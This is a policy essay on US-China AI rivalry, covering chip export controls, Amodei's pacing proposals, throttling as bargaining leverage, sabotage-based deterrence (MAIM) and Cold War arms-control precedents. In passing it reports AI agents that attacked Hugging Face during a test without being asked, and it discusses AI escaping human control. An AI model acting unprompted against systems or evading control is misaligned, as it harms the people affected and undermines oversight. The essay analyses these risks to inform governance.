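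A few months later DeepSeek came close to American performance at lower cost, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they mattered more than ever. He expected that building AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips. Unless China could get that many, the United States and its allies would be alone in having such systems, at least for a while, and might use them to build better ones and make their lead last. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security at Anthropic, made a similar case to a Senate committee in December 2025, calling access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025).

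Up to this point the lead was mostly a way to win, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) Amodei also gave it a safety purpose. He argued that denying autocracies chips for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. He returned to the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). The Toda Peace Institute summarises that version as a group of democracies that coordinate regulation, share advanced chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access, with universal membership as a distant hope. The institute objects that a bioweapon or an out-of-control AI system would not stop at the coalition's borders.

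In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that by September 2026 it was time to slow AI development, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time for safety research. His plan has three steps: companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democracies agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

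Amodei argues that developers in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026). If they slowed by more, he thinks, those projects would pull ahead and run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If the projects avoided disaster, he thinks they would be able to dominate democracies militarily. A larger lead would therefore allow a greater slowdown, and most of his requests to Washington would increase the lead. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that he asks the government not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also asks for stronger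 protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

Suppose, for illustration, that American developers are six months ahead and both countries normally progress at the same speed. Over the next two years, the Americans could work at three-quarters speed, delaying themselves by six months, and finish level with China. If controls also held Chinese developers to three-quarters speed, the Americans could drop to half speed, delaying themselves by a year, and still finish level.

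The plan also has a gap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lead at six or seven months, which is too short for the year or two that Amodei hopes for unless Chinese developers slowed as well. The same analysis suggests that they might, because they save effort by distilling American models, copying methods that already work and learning from published research, which ChinaTalk calls "drafting". If drafting gives Chinese companies six months of progress and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap may barely change. Restricting what American developers can use, such as their computing power, would reduce their lead more, though ChinaTalk doubts that it would eliminate it.

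Anthropic has given up a little of its lead. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei has also proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to build its successor. If Chinese developers kept moving at full speed, two 90-day waits would use up nearly all of a six- or seven-month lead.

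In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop more powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, reads him as saying that the American lead is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that the lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the proposed precautions are too weak. Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, so Amodei, its chief executive, is not a neutral judge of how many they should have.

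The argument depends on Chinese developers being less careful than American ones. If they were equally careful, who came first would matter less for safety, though it would still matter for military power. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues run Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which participants act as governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), their paper on the game, reports that participants portray China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States, and AI companies as more irresponsible than either government. A game is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do. But Amodei's expectation is also a forecast, and China's checks on models before release count somewhat against it.

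### Fewer developers to bring into an agreement

Each additional developer at the frontier is one more that could break a limit. If each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping to it, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is 73 per cent with three developers and 53 per cent with six. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier, and one Chinese company, DeepSeek. In his view, whether a Chinese company can continue to do so depends largely on how many chips it can get.

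The strongest version of this argument is that if no Chinese developer can reach the frontier for some years, Congress could impose binding limits without first persuading Beijing. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for pacing AI development to endanger the Western lead. ChinaTalk's analysis similarly concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China in order to regulate.

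Chip controls, however, do nothing about the race among the American companies. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination between them are legally difficult and would need government support. President Trump has shown little interest in providing it. Laurie Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that he rejected the calls for a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". A lead makes it possible to regulate safely, but a president who thinks whoever is first wins will try to extend it.

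The group may also not stay small, since a Chinese developer shut out today could return in several years with Chinese chips. This mechanism therefore works best if the United States uses that time to set limits that others could later adopt.

### Chips for the Chinese armed forces

The same processors can rank videos for ByteDance or simulate a nuclear weapon. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, warned Congress that selling H200 chips to China would help its armed forces with nuclear weapons design, cyber warfare and autonomous drones. Esposito and Sergi (2026) quote him as saying that the sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization" (*Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). American prosecutors made the same point in December 2025, hours before Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.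 They announced that they had stopped at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips from reaching China illegally, and the US attorney in Houston called the chips "integral to modern military applications" (Miles Kellerman, *Economic Statecraft on Chaos Mode*).

Denying China AI technology would make a military race less likely mainly by easing the pressure on American planners. If the Pentagon expected China to field capable drone swarms in ten years instead of five, it would have more time to test its own. Chinese planners would feel more pressure to rush, since they would be further behind.

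A bigger problem for the argument is that the military may need only a small share of China's chips. Suppose China had a million advanced chips and its armed forces needed 20,000 of them. If controls cut the national supply in half, the military share would rise from 2 per cent to 4 per cent, and the government could take any chips the military lacked from commercial users. Controls would therefore hurt companies such as Alibaba long before they hurt the People's Liberation Army. Bauschard makes a related point about the drones Amodei describes, which also need minerals, factories, engineers and trained units. China is well supplied with minerals and factories.

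Supporters have a good answer if military power comes to depend on the best general systems. Training one takes a large share of a country's computing power, and running thousands of hacking agents at once could take far more. An army could not get that much by seizing a few warehouses of chips. But the military argument then depends on the race to build general systems, and it applies much less to targeting software or drones that can run on modest hardware.

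It is also hard to tell how well denial has worked. Kellerman cites the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that agencies had set no measurable targets for sanctions and export controls against Russia. He thinks the problem extends to export controls in general.

### Throttling as a way to get a deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib start from the premise that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. Throttling means using American control over supply to restrict what Chinese AI needs, above all computing power.

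Invented numbers help show the steps that lead to this conclusion. Suppose catching up with the United States is worth 10 to Chinese leaders, and staying behind without a deal is worth 0. A deal that froze both countries where they stand would make AI safer but leave China second, so it is worth 1. A deal that limited both countries without locking in their ranking is worth 5.

1. If Chinese leaders think they have a 60 per cent chance of catching up without a deal, refusing is worth 6. They turn down both deals.
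2. If throttling would cut that chance to 20 per cent, refusing is worth only 2. They still turn down the deal that keeps them second, but the mutual deal now looks better than going on alone.
3. Washington therefore has to make a threat and an offer together. The threat makes refusal less attractive, and the offer has to be fair enough to beat what remains.
4. Washington must also ease off if China signs. If it intends to throttle China either way, signing brings China less, and Beijing has less reason to slow down.

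The subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", fits this last step if "trade" is a verb. The United States would stop throttling in exchange for China slowing down somewhat.

Goldstein and Salib, like Amodei, want pacing and a strong American bargaining position, but they use export controls differently. Amodei's third step is to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay whatever China signs, the United States cannot offer to relax them in return for an agreement. To Beijing, his proposal looks much like the deal that Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse, since China would slow down and still not get the chips. According to Laurie Chen, the state-backed Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook" that would hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from governing the technology. Nothing in the editorial suggests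 that Beijing saw the proposal as an offer, though an editorial is not a negotiating position.

Amodei could reply that Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear losing control of AI and would slow down without being offered anything in return. If so, a deal in the example would be worth more to them and the threat would be less necessary. The lead would also matter less, because China would be less likely to race ahead while others were being careful.

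### A threat needs something left to cut

Goldstein and Salib's threat would have little force if China ran its AI entirely on Chinese chips, because China would then have little to lose from refusing a deal. Critics of decoupling raise this problem about leverage, and Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, favours selective over total decoupling for a similar reason in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*.

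Until November 2026, Washington could still cut off much of China's access to computing power. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that China rented two-fifths of its AI compute from abroad. A credible threat to remove that compute might have given Washington a lot of leverage in negotiations, but it started removing it under the remote-access rule without asking for anything in return. Washington can still offer to restore access by granting licences under the rule, but the offer will lose value as Chinese chips improve. It will probably lose value faster than an unused threat would have, because Chinese companies now have to look for replacements.

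Renting chips to Chinese customers preserves more American leverage than selling them, particularly if the chips are on American soil. A chip shipped to Shanghai works for years whatever the American government later decides, whereas a data centre's operator can cut off a customer in an afternoon. ChinaTalk considers it a flaw that the new rule does not apply inside the United States and could push Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia to ones in northern Virginia. That move might strengthen America's bargaining position with China, although using the chips there would also help the Chinese customers to catch up.

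Congress could also give up the leverage. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports three bills on chip controls, including the AI Overwatch Act. The version Esposito and Sergi describe would require officials to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than the H200. That would stop a president from giving up the lead for little in return, but it would also stop a president from trading such chips for Chinese limits on AI unless Congress changed the law.

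Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to argue that selling to China would keep it dependent on American chips. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* (2026) rejects this because China already depends on those chips and is still investing heavily in its own industry. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200 chips for 2026, but their government indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. That would give Washington leverage over the companies that want the chips, but much less over the officials who would sign a treaty.

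China can also restrict supplies that the United States needs. Trivium China Podcast's *Nobody Knows Where the Line Is, and That's the Problem* introduces an interview in which Evan Medeiros, a former White House official for Asia, discusses how the trade war became a supply-chain war in April 2025 and why Beijing keeps choosing chokepoints that affect American national security. According to GZERO Media, Chinese retaliation worked and Trump backed down. If Beijing answered a cut in computing power with a cut in rare earths, Washington might give way first, and Chinese leaders who expected that would not take the threat to cut computing power seriously. Goldstein and Salib's proposal therefore depends on American mineral supplies as well as on Chinese chips.

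### Whether a large lead invites an attack

A lead big enough to make the United States comfortable could frighten China into drastic action. Critics of decoupling blame chip controls for China's fear that its time to act is running out, but Bauschard treats that fear as a drawback of the lead itself, however the United States obtained it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that any American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would face a dilemma. If China can steal the project's research, it can keep pace, and if it can't, it has more reason to use force. Secrecy is unlikely to help, because China could watch the project's energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. China might hold back if it thought it could win the race, but it would think so only if the race were dangerously close. The paper also cites the Intelligence Rising games,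 in which the runners-up regularly end up in direct military conflict. The people who run the games say they have become significantly more concerned about such a conflict.

Supporters can reply, drawing on *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), that a leading United States could make preventive war less likely by showing that it will not use its advantage to crush its rivals. The paper argues that this would benefit the United States as well as its adversaries, since a war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging. During the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of the ability to win a nuclear war. Companies would need to show restraint too, because foreign armed forces do not always distinguish them from the state. For example, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers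 took it as a sign of American capabilities.

Supporters of decoupling can also argue that open trade is not obviously safer. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, model two states that bargain while trade shifts power between them. The declining state may start a trade war before it becomes too weak to win one. Moderate trade barriers can prevent this by reducing what it would gain from such a war. Both states give up some wealth, but they keep trading. Applied to AI, the model suggests that if unrestricted chip sales would let China catch up in two years, Washington might panic and cut off all sales, whereas steady limits would give it less reason to. But the model covers only trade wars, so we can infer little from it about whether China would bomb a data centre.

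These replies work better for a modest lead than for a decisive one. If the United States had a one-year lead and openly spent it on testing, China would be behind but not helpless. The military superiority that Amodei proposed in 2024 is much closer to what *The Manhattan Trap* warns about. Chinese leaders would have trouble telling which kind of lead the United States was seeking, because both begin with it withholding chips and building larger data centres. American evaluators inside American companies would do little to reassure them.

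## The case that rivals can compete and still restrain themselves

Supporters and critics of decoupling both expect trade in AI to strongly affect restraint, but in opposite directions. A third group treats the two as mostly separate questions. On this view, Washington could refuse to sell Beijing any chips and still agree with it to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, because both would lose from a war that neither intended. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties for more than two decades while the West embargoed technology exports to the Soviet Union.

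### What enemies have in common

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, is the classic statement of this view. It defines arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive, or cheaper to prepare for. This cooperation doesn't require trust, trade, or even disarmament. For example, if two countries keep their bombers on open runways, each has a reason to attack first, before its own bombers are destroyed. If both replace the bombers with submarine missiles that can survive a first strike, both have less reason to rush, even if neither has fewer weapons. Schelling and Halperin also counted informal restraint as arms control, where each side holds back as long as the other does.

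Rivals can most easily agree on limits that barely affect who wins, and they can agree on more of them when winning matters less. Suppose each country values winning the AI race at 10, losing it at −10 and an accidental war at −100. A limit that cuts the chance of such a war from 10 per cent to 5 per cent is worth 5 to each country, whoever is ahead. But the limit may slow one country more than the other. Winning and losing are 20 apart, so a country loses 0.2 for each percentage point off its chance of winning, and it should accept the limit if its chance falls by less than 25 points. If winning is worth 100 and losing −100, it should refuse any limit that lowers its chance by more than 2.5 points.

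The Carnegie Endowment applies a similar test to sharing safety research. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. Methods of checking whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control might pass that test, although learning how to test for a dangerous ability can bring researchers close to knowing how to build it.

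People have applied this reasoning to AI for years. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) wanted the United States to stay ahead in military AI while holding official talks with China and Russia on AI in nuclear command, similar to Cold War arms talks. They expected AI to bring only incremental military improvements for the foreseeable future, a prediction that looks less safe now that AI agents can break into companies' networks. They also wanted American and Chinese researchers and companies to work together as a buffer against political tension, so they saw restraint as at least partly connected to commercial ties.

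Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that the United States can gain from cooperating on safety without trusting China, sharing frontier models with it or slowing down. Their main example is a cyber incident that spreads through third countries and software that both sides use. Each government would want to contain it, whichever country's AI started it. One obstacle, they say, is that a laboratory that reports a failure helps everyone but bears the burden itself and may show attackers where it is weak.

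Chinese scholars hold this view too. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. In a paper for Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Xiao asks both countries to "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities". *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would still need enough confidence that the other was also holding back, but it could get that from evidence instead of goodwill.

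On 20 November 2026, CNBC asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent how the United States could limit military AI together with China and still win the race. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he called these "two very different" matters. America had to stay ahead in the race, he said, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that a rule requiring human involvement before any major military operation starts had "nothing to do with competition". Bessent was pursuing both aims at the time. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the lead American official on maintaining relations with China, and his department had helped write that week's rule against renting chips to Chinese companies.

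Bessent's distinction works better for the race to build general systems than for the military one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. A rule that makes them wait for a person's approval would slow them down. Liao supports clear limits anyway, because commanders under pressure may otherwise come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The Pentagon faces the same trade-off. In September it announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones, according to Frudd.

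Both governments must also be willing to keep trade separate from restraint. When American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls, and the talks made no meaningful progress. Carnegie still advises Washington to keep talking, but to refuse any deal that trades chips for safety commitments.

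Later that year the two governments did agree that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* reports that the negotiations took more than a year, partly because Chinese officials distrust American proposals to reduce risk and partly because Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere. Washington tightened its chip controls in October 2023 and again within weeks of the agreement, so decoupling evidently didn't prevent it. But neither government gave up much by agreeing, since neither is likely to have wanted a machine to start a nuclear war.

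### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that promises alone are unlikely to hold, because armed forces want the capabilities that a voluntary pause would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. It argues that fear will restrain the rivals instead. Its term for this, "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), echoes the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War, when neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

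Suppose the United States started a project to build superintelligence. China would be in danger whether the Americans lost control of the system or kept control and used it to dominate, so it would try to stop the project. It could begin by spying, then have insiders or hackers secretly sabotage the training, then openly attack the cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. American leaders who expected this would not start the project. Chinese leaders would hold back for the same reason, and neither country would need to sign an agreement.

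Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists but has to be maintained. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. They want governments to agree, similarly, not to fortify their data centres. They also want governments to build the centres away from cities and make clear which acts would bring which response. A country could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help it avoid sabotaging ordinary commercial services. None of this depends on trade, and the same strategy calls for making AI chips at home and tracking where other AI chips go.

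The nuclear comparison has some problems. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but a government would have to decide that a rival's AI project had become intolerable while it was still unfinished, perhaps from patchy intelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

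Decoupling might bring that point closer. Hendrycks and colleagues note that many of the top researchers on an American project would have to be Chinese nationals. A laboratory that employed no Chinese nationals and used no Chinese components would probably be harder to sabotage quietly, so China would have fewer options short of force.

The threat of sabotage also doesn't affect both sides equally. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers commissioned by the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, and its contributors disagree about how dangerous the race is. One of them, Karl Mueller, points out that a country losing the race might willingly attack the leader's data centres and accept the loss of its own weaker ones. The threat of sabotage would then do more to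 deter the leader from racing than to deter the follower from attacking.

### Two rivalries with open trade

History gives at least one example of each combination of trade and restraint.

| Rivals | Trade | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany, 1898–1912 | Close | No agreed limits; a naval race |
| United States, Britain and Japan, 1922–1936 | Close | Agreed ratios of battleships |
| United States and Soviet Union, to 1962 | Western embargo on strategic goods | Very little; a rapid nuclear build-up |
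| United States and Soviet Union, 1963–1987 | Embargo continues | Hotline, test ban and missile treaties |

Before the First World War, Germany sold more to Britain than to any other country. It still passed a Navy Law in 1898 that provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted a fleet so strong that Britain would not risk fighting it. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so advanced that it made the rest of Britain's fleet look outdated and gave Germany a chance to catch up. Germany increased its orders to four large warships a year in 1908, and Britain ordered eight in its 1909 programme.

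Even the arms industries had links with each other. British companies made armour plate under licence, using a process that the German steelmaker Krupp had developed. Such links are closer to today's shared AI supply chain than ordinary trade is, and they didn't stop the race either.

The British and German governments tried to negotiate. In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin to discuss a naval slowdown. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany went to war on the continent, the British refused, and Germany passed another navy law. Germany eventually slowed down mostly because of money, as its army needed more and Britain kept outbuilding it. In 1913 Tirpitz said he could accept 16 British battleships for every 10 German ones, but the countries never turned this into a treaty.

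Ten years after Haldane's visit, on 6 February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It capped the total weight of each country's battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000 (a ratio of 5:5:3), and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship of these types could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the five countries stopped building them for ten years.

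The rivals traded heavily, with the United States buying roughly two-fifths of Japan's exports, mostly silk. But the treaty probably owed more to cost, since governments with war debts were reluctant to pay for another race. In return for Japan accepting a smaller fleet, the Americans and British promised not to strengthen their bases across much of the western Pacific. Japan asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but American negotiators knew it would settle for 60 because codebreakers had read its telegrams.

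Navies then competed where the treaty set no limits. It did not cap the number of cruisers, so they built cruisers of the largest size allowed, 10,000 tons. Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936, while it was still buying most of its oil from the United States.

### The Cold War under an embargo

The closest precedent for today's chip controls began in November 1949, when the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom. It eventually included every NATO member except Iceland, as well as Japan and Australia. CoCom had a small office in Paris and no treaty. Its members kept three lists of goods to withhold from communist countries, covering weapons, nuclear equipment, and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. A member needed the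 consent of all the others to sell a listed item. Trade in unlisted goods could continue, although the United States restricted more than its allies did.

During the first years of the embargo, the United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons quickly. The American stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to about 25,500 in 1962, and the Soviet stockpile grew from a handful to about 3,300. The two countries did restrain themselves in a few ways. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 kept military bases off that continent, and both countries stopped nuclear tests in late 1958. However, the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the next month exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever.

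Bad information made the Cold War arms race worse. Many Americans in the late 1950s believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few missiles able to reach America. This supports the critics of decoupling who worry that countries overestimate rivals they can't see. But Soviet secrecy, not the Western embargo, had hidden how few missiles there were.

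From 1963 the same two governments, under the same embargo, started to agree on limits:

- The hotline agreement of June 1963 set up a direct teleprinter link between the capitals.
- The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.
- The SALT I interim agreement of May 1972 froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The Soviet Union could have more launchers, while the United States had more bombers and more warheads per missile.
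- The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day, limited each country to two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors each. A protocol of 1974 cut this to one site.
- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, and let inspectors watch.

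The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was probably the biggest reason for the change. It brought both leaders close to a nuclear war that neither wanted, and their messages to each other took hours to arrive. Satellites then let each side count the other's missile silos without asking permission. Radioactive fallout had turned the public against nuclear tests in the open air. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had also roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so a freeze would no longer leave it far behind.

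Washington used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep Moscow from misreading American moves, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The article treats the hotline as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals understand each other's actions without limiting their weapons. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was another, meant to prevent crises between the two navies. Such measures are easier than treaties to agree on and to abandon. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under a similar European arrangement.

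The embargo tightened at times, even as the treaties accumulated. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, CoCom members stopped granting exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union. In June 1987 the US Senate voted to ban Toshiba's products because a subsidiary had sold the Soviets machine tools that could make submarines quieter. President Reagan signed the INF Treaty less than six months later.

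Other trade did grow, however. Moscow bought a large amount of American grain in the summer of 1972, soon after SALT I, and President Nixon used the prospect of trade to encourage cooperation. It's hard to say how much the trade helped. When Congress tied trade benefits to the right of Soviet Jews to emigrate, Moscow rejected the terms in January 1975 and lost much of what it had hoped for. The arms talks went on, and the two countries signed a second SALT treaty in 1979, although the Senate never ratified it.

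The treaties also restrained the two countries less than one might expect from so many agreements. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. The treaties could still count as a success by Schelling and Halperin's definition if they made war less likely, but they did little to slow the arms race until 1987.

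The Biological Weapons Convention failed almost completely. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, a month before the ABM Treaty, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the programme belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on bad meat until Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the truth in 1992.

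Moscow broke the ABM Treaty as well, by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty didn't allow one. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and took the radar down. A weapons laboratory, though, looks like any other drug factory from orbit. The embargo was the same in both cases, so it can't explain why one breach was discovered so much sooner. AI training is more like the laboratory than the radar, which is why supporters of an AI agreement worry so much about how to verify compliance.

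### How much four cases can settle

Britain and Germany show that trade isn't enough to produce restraint. The Cold War after 1963 shows that rivals can restrain themselves without much trade, at least in strategic technology.

Trade could still make a large difference to whether rivals restrain themselves. Suppose that 60 per cent of rivals that trade closely agree on limits, and only 20 per cent of those that don't. Trade would then triple the chance of restraint, yet a historian could find an example for every row of the table. The table gives one case for each combination because one is enough to show that the combination is possible, but that doesn't show how common each combination is. Two of the cases also aren't independent, because they involve the same superpowers, which carried what they learned in the first period into the second.

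Trade may matter more for AI than it did for missiles. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, would enforce an AI agreement partly by making access to new chips, design tools and cloud computing depend on compliance. America couldn't have done this with Soviet missiles, because it didn't supply the parts. Like the critics of decoupling, Brundage says countries with separate chip supplies might have less incentive to negotiate. He thinks monitoring computing power could still be feasible in that case, because advanced chip factories are so expensive that they are hard to hide.

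### How AI differs from missiles

The Soviet and American governments owned their missiles, so they could limit them directly by treaty. Private companies build most frontier AI, and a treaty would have to bind them through domestic law. Treaties have already restricted private industry in this way. The Washington treaty stopped work on warships in private yards, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. But AI developers would lose more from a halt than the shipyards, whose battleships only governments bought, because they have millions of other customers.

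Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think companies may have commercial reasons to accept rules. Governments might pay more for compliant systems, help cover the cost of complying, and bar companies that refuse to comply from valuable markets. This argument gets weaker as the two countries close their markets to each other.

Vaynman and Volpe consider civilian use a bigger obstacle. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but inspecting an AI model's code and training data may reveal both commercial and military secrets. A government therefore has reason to refuse inspections even if it would like a limit on AI.

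They propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could require weapons to use separate hardware, isolated networks or digital watermarks. They point to long-range missiles and space rockets, which both superpowers deployed in similar ways in the 1960s. By the 1970s, observers could tell them apart because the missiles sat in hardened silos in remote places, while the space rockets still stood above ground.

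The comparison is helpful but may make the proposal look better than it is. Armed forces moved missiles into silos to protect them from attack, so the visible difference added no cost. Separate hardware for military AI would be an extra expense, and a government that wanted to cheat could run its war planning on an ordinary commercial model and leave out the watermark. A cartel with both American and Chinese members would also be harder to form if each country had already barred the other's companies.

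AI also changes faster than countries can negotiate treaties. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate and the INF Treaty took six, while developers may replace their best models several times in two years. A limit on a particular capability or model size could be out of date before anyone signed it. Countries got around numerical limits even in the naval and missile races, where technology changed more slowly. Rules about who makes a decision should last longer, because "a person must approve the strike" means the same thing whichever model is used to recommend it.

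Sarah Kreps replies that she thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), when governments must guess what their rivals have. A faster race with more openness could shorten that period and give both sides a clearer picture. Brundage disagrees, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and the consequences get worse as models improve. For two decoupling countries, Brundage's argument is stronger. Kreps's argument requires openness as well as speed, and governments that bar each other's chips and models seem unlikely to volunteer details of their progress.

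More fundamentally, researchers disagree about what the winner would get. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that the first country with superintelligent AI could gain complete dominance, even over a nuclear power. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts it. To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would have to destroy all of its enemy's weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, with no realistic test beforehand. The enemy could respond with decoys, with missiles that change course at random, or by smuggling bombs into the country in advance. Fearon notes that North Korea's small arsenal already protects it from countries with much larger economies.

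If Fearon is right, the prize is closer to the 10 than the 100 in the invented example, and governments can accept limits that somewhat reduce their chance of winning. He also thinks both countries would share an interest in keeping AI-designed weapons away from terrorists, though AI's many civilian uses would make that extremely difficult. But Mueller stresses in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A Chinese leader who shared Trump's view that the winner takes everything would have reason to refuse almost any limit that favoured the United States.

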